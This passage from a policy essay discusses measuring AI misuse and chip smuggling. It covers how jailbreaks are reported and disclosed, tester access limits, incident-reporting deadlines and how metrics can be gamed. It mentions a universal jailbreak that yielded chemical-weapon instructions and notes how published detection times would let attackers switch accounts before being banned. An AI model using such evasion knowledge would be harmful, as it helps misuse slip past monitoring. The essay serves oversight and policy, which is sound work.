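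The reward comes from fines the government collects, so it gives an employee of a large American manufacturer much more reason to come forward than it gives an employee of a shell company with no money. The 60-day deadline would also add to the workload of a bureau that already has too few investigators.

For the chip indicator, the most useful result might be a better estimate of how much smuggling officials miss. If informants reported 40 schemes in a year and BIS already knew about 12 of them, that would suggest BIS detects about 30% of schemes, with a plausible range of 17% to 47%. The reports would not be a random sample, since some kinds of smuggler employ more people who might talk. But they would be evidence about chip smuggling, whereas Epoch had to guess the detection rate from other crimes.

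The Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes the vote as unanimous. A House committee had approved a matching bill in April, but the Senate's bill was still pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). Eastland names three chip bills as part of December's defence package, which includes the Chip Security Act, but this bill is not among them.

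### Who hears about a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way for researchers to report dangerous jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

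Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on buttons in its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

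Companies may have a legal reason for ignoring such reports, because a written record that they knew about a danger could help a victim prove negligence. Companies also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, and they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks.

After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set up a more open arrangement, an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing an agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies what they find, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like other companies to do the same, and to cover biological and chemical weapons too.

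They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year and grade them on one scale. It would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the companies a limited period to fix the problem, and then let the researcher publish. Software security has worked this way since 1988, when the American coordination centre CERT/CC began handling reports of flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre.

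The clearinghouse would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and how long each jailbreak took to fix. The time to fix would show how long other attackers could reuse a shared jailbreak. Frequency is harder to interpret, because a popular model would attract more researchers and so more reports, even if it were harder to break. To estimate how many attempts a successful jailbreak takes, the clearinghouse would have to ask researchers how many times they tried and how many hours they spent, including on models they failed to break. It would need very good security, because it would hold many working jailbreaks.

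### Too little time, too little access

Outside testers could produce more comparable counts, but companies control how long they can test and what they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some testers now get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, and many share one connection to the model, with a limit on how many requests they can send.

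Suppose four groups share a connection that allows ten requests a minute for five days. Each group can send 18,000 requests. The first round of FAR.AI's test used 40 requests for each of 1,500 combinations of techniques, or 60,000 requests per model. With its share of the connection, one group would need almost 17 days to finish that round for one model.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these limits exist because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A tester who publishes an embarrassing count may get less time with the next model.

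Charnock and colleagues divide testers' access to a model into three levels. Testers at the lowest level can only send requests and read the answers. Those at the middle level also get some of the model's internal data and substantial information about how the company built and tested it. Those at the highest level can inspect and retrain the model. The lowest level is enough to count an ordinary attacker's attempts. Testing an attacker who knows how the filters work requires details of those filters, which would also help a real attacker if they leaked. Companies can reduce that risk with temporary accounts, logs of what each tester opens, and rooms where testers read sensitive documents on site.

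The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A regulator that wanted comparable jailbreak counts could define appropriate access as a minimum number of requests and working days.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would be especially useful for measuring detection time, because they could coordinate a red-team exercise and take the times directly from the company's logs.

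How much the public should trust the evaluators' figures would depend on their contract with the company. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end the contract at any time, they have the same reason as other testers to avoid displeasing it. A stronger contract would run for a fixed term, let a government body or independent panel choose the evaluators, and allow them to publish agreed figures without the company's consent. These commitments are voluntary, so a company could also withdraw from them.

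### Reporting laws start the clock too late

Laws on AI incidents set reporting deadlines, which don't measure how long detection takes. California's frontier AI law gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

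All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A company could overlook an attacker for six months and still meet every deadline by telling the authorities the day it noticed. It would break California's rule if it noticed the attacker within an hour but waited 16 days to report.

The EU's code comes closest to providing a detection time, because companies following it report an incident's start and end dates, or their best estimates. If they also reported when they first noticed the incident, the regulator could calculate the delay. But these rules mainly cover serious harm, so they would leave out most jailbreaks and banned accounts.

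Audits could cover those cases, since an auditor can examine logs from a year in which nothing went badly wrong. Illinois has an audit law for leading AI developers, which could help if the audits include detection times and failed detections. Checking only that a company has a monitoring policy would measure its effort rather than its results. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for model safeguards. The bill's latest outline would generally leave states free to enforce laws that protect people at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

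### How a target would distort the figures

Once somebody's budget, licence or reputation depends on an indicator, it becomes tempting to improve the figure without improving the control.

An official who has to halve the number of unlocated chips could relabel them, most quickly by accepting a signed letter from each owner as proof that a chip is in place or destroyed. Random audits are a good safeguard, and they can be small if the cheating is widespread. If 20% of the certificates of destruction are false, checking 14 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The audit office should choose the certificates itself, and the total should be published with the number of chips that changed category during the year.

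The average number of attempts needed to jailbreak a model can rise because the test has become easier for the company to pass. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing an answer that is at least partly useful and a 0.1% chance of producing a complete one. If the organisers stop accepting partial answers, the average rises from 100 attempts to 1,000 without any change to the model. Hiring less experienced testers could have a similar effect.

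A fixed protocol prevents this, but a company can train its model to pass a test that never changes. The outside group that runs the test should therefore keep some of its attacks secret and replace them regularly. When it has to change the rules, it should test the same model under both the old and new rules, so readers can see how much of the change in results comes from the rules. Updating a test can be expensive. One evaluation company told Axios that unpublished software flaws for a cyber test would cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

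The easiest way for a company to improve its detection times is to define misuse narrowly. In the earlier example of 20 red-team accounts, the company never detected six, or 30%. If it decided afterwards that four of those six had been doing legitimate research, it would have missed only two of 16, or 12.5%. An outside red team can prevent this by writing down, before the test starts, what counts as misuse and when it begins. The company could still dispute a case, but the report should give the result with and without it.

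### What to publish and what to keep secret

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export control law to release confidential data on chip licences. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The release let outsiders compare the names on the applications with what reporters had found about those firms. They could spot the application linked to Megaspeed much more easily than they could have from a national total.

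People can misread even detailed data by assuming it shows more than it does. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, points out that approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, and that the records marked the approved orders he lists as "not shipped". Adding all 879,000 approved chips to China's stock would therefore have been a mistake.

Officials have good reasons to keep some chip data secret. A list of data centres that failed a location check would warn smugglers that investigators were coming, and an exact breakdown by country would show them where checks were weakest. National totals reveal much less. Officials could release the country figures a year later and company names once a case had closed.

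Publishing jailbreak figures is much less dangerous than publishing the methods. An attacker who reads that a model takes 60 hours to break still has to break it, although the figure helps them choose the weakest model. FAR.AI's leaderboard already gives them that information, and also puts pressure on the lowest-ranked companies. Researchers should share the exact prompts and harmful answers only with the affected companies and government experts, but they could describe the general technique after a fix.

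Detection time is the most sensitive of the three figures. If a company announced that it usually bans an attacker after two days, a careful attacker would change accounts after one. Results for each scenario would help attackers even more, because they might reveal that the company detects 300 requests a day but misses three. The company could give the regulator the full results and publish ranges for the median detection time and the share of cases never detected.

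Ranges can also hide the trend. If the published bands were "under a day", "one to seven days" and "over a week", a company that cut its median from six days to two would appear to have made no progress. The company could solve this by releasing exact figures after a year, provided its monitoring had changed enough by then that the old figures were of little use to attackers.

Before a company sees its results, it should commit to publishing them, whatever the delay. Otherwise it could publish only the figures from good years and cite security as the reason for withholding the others.
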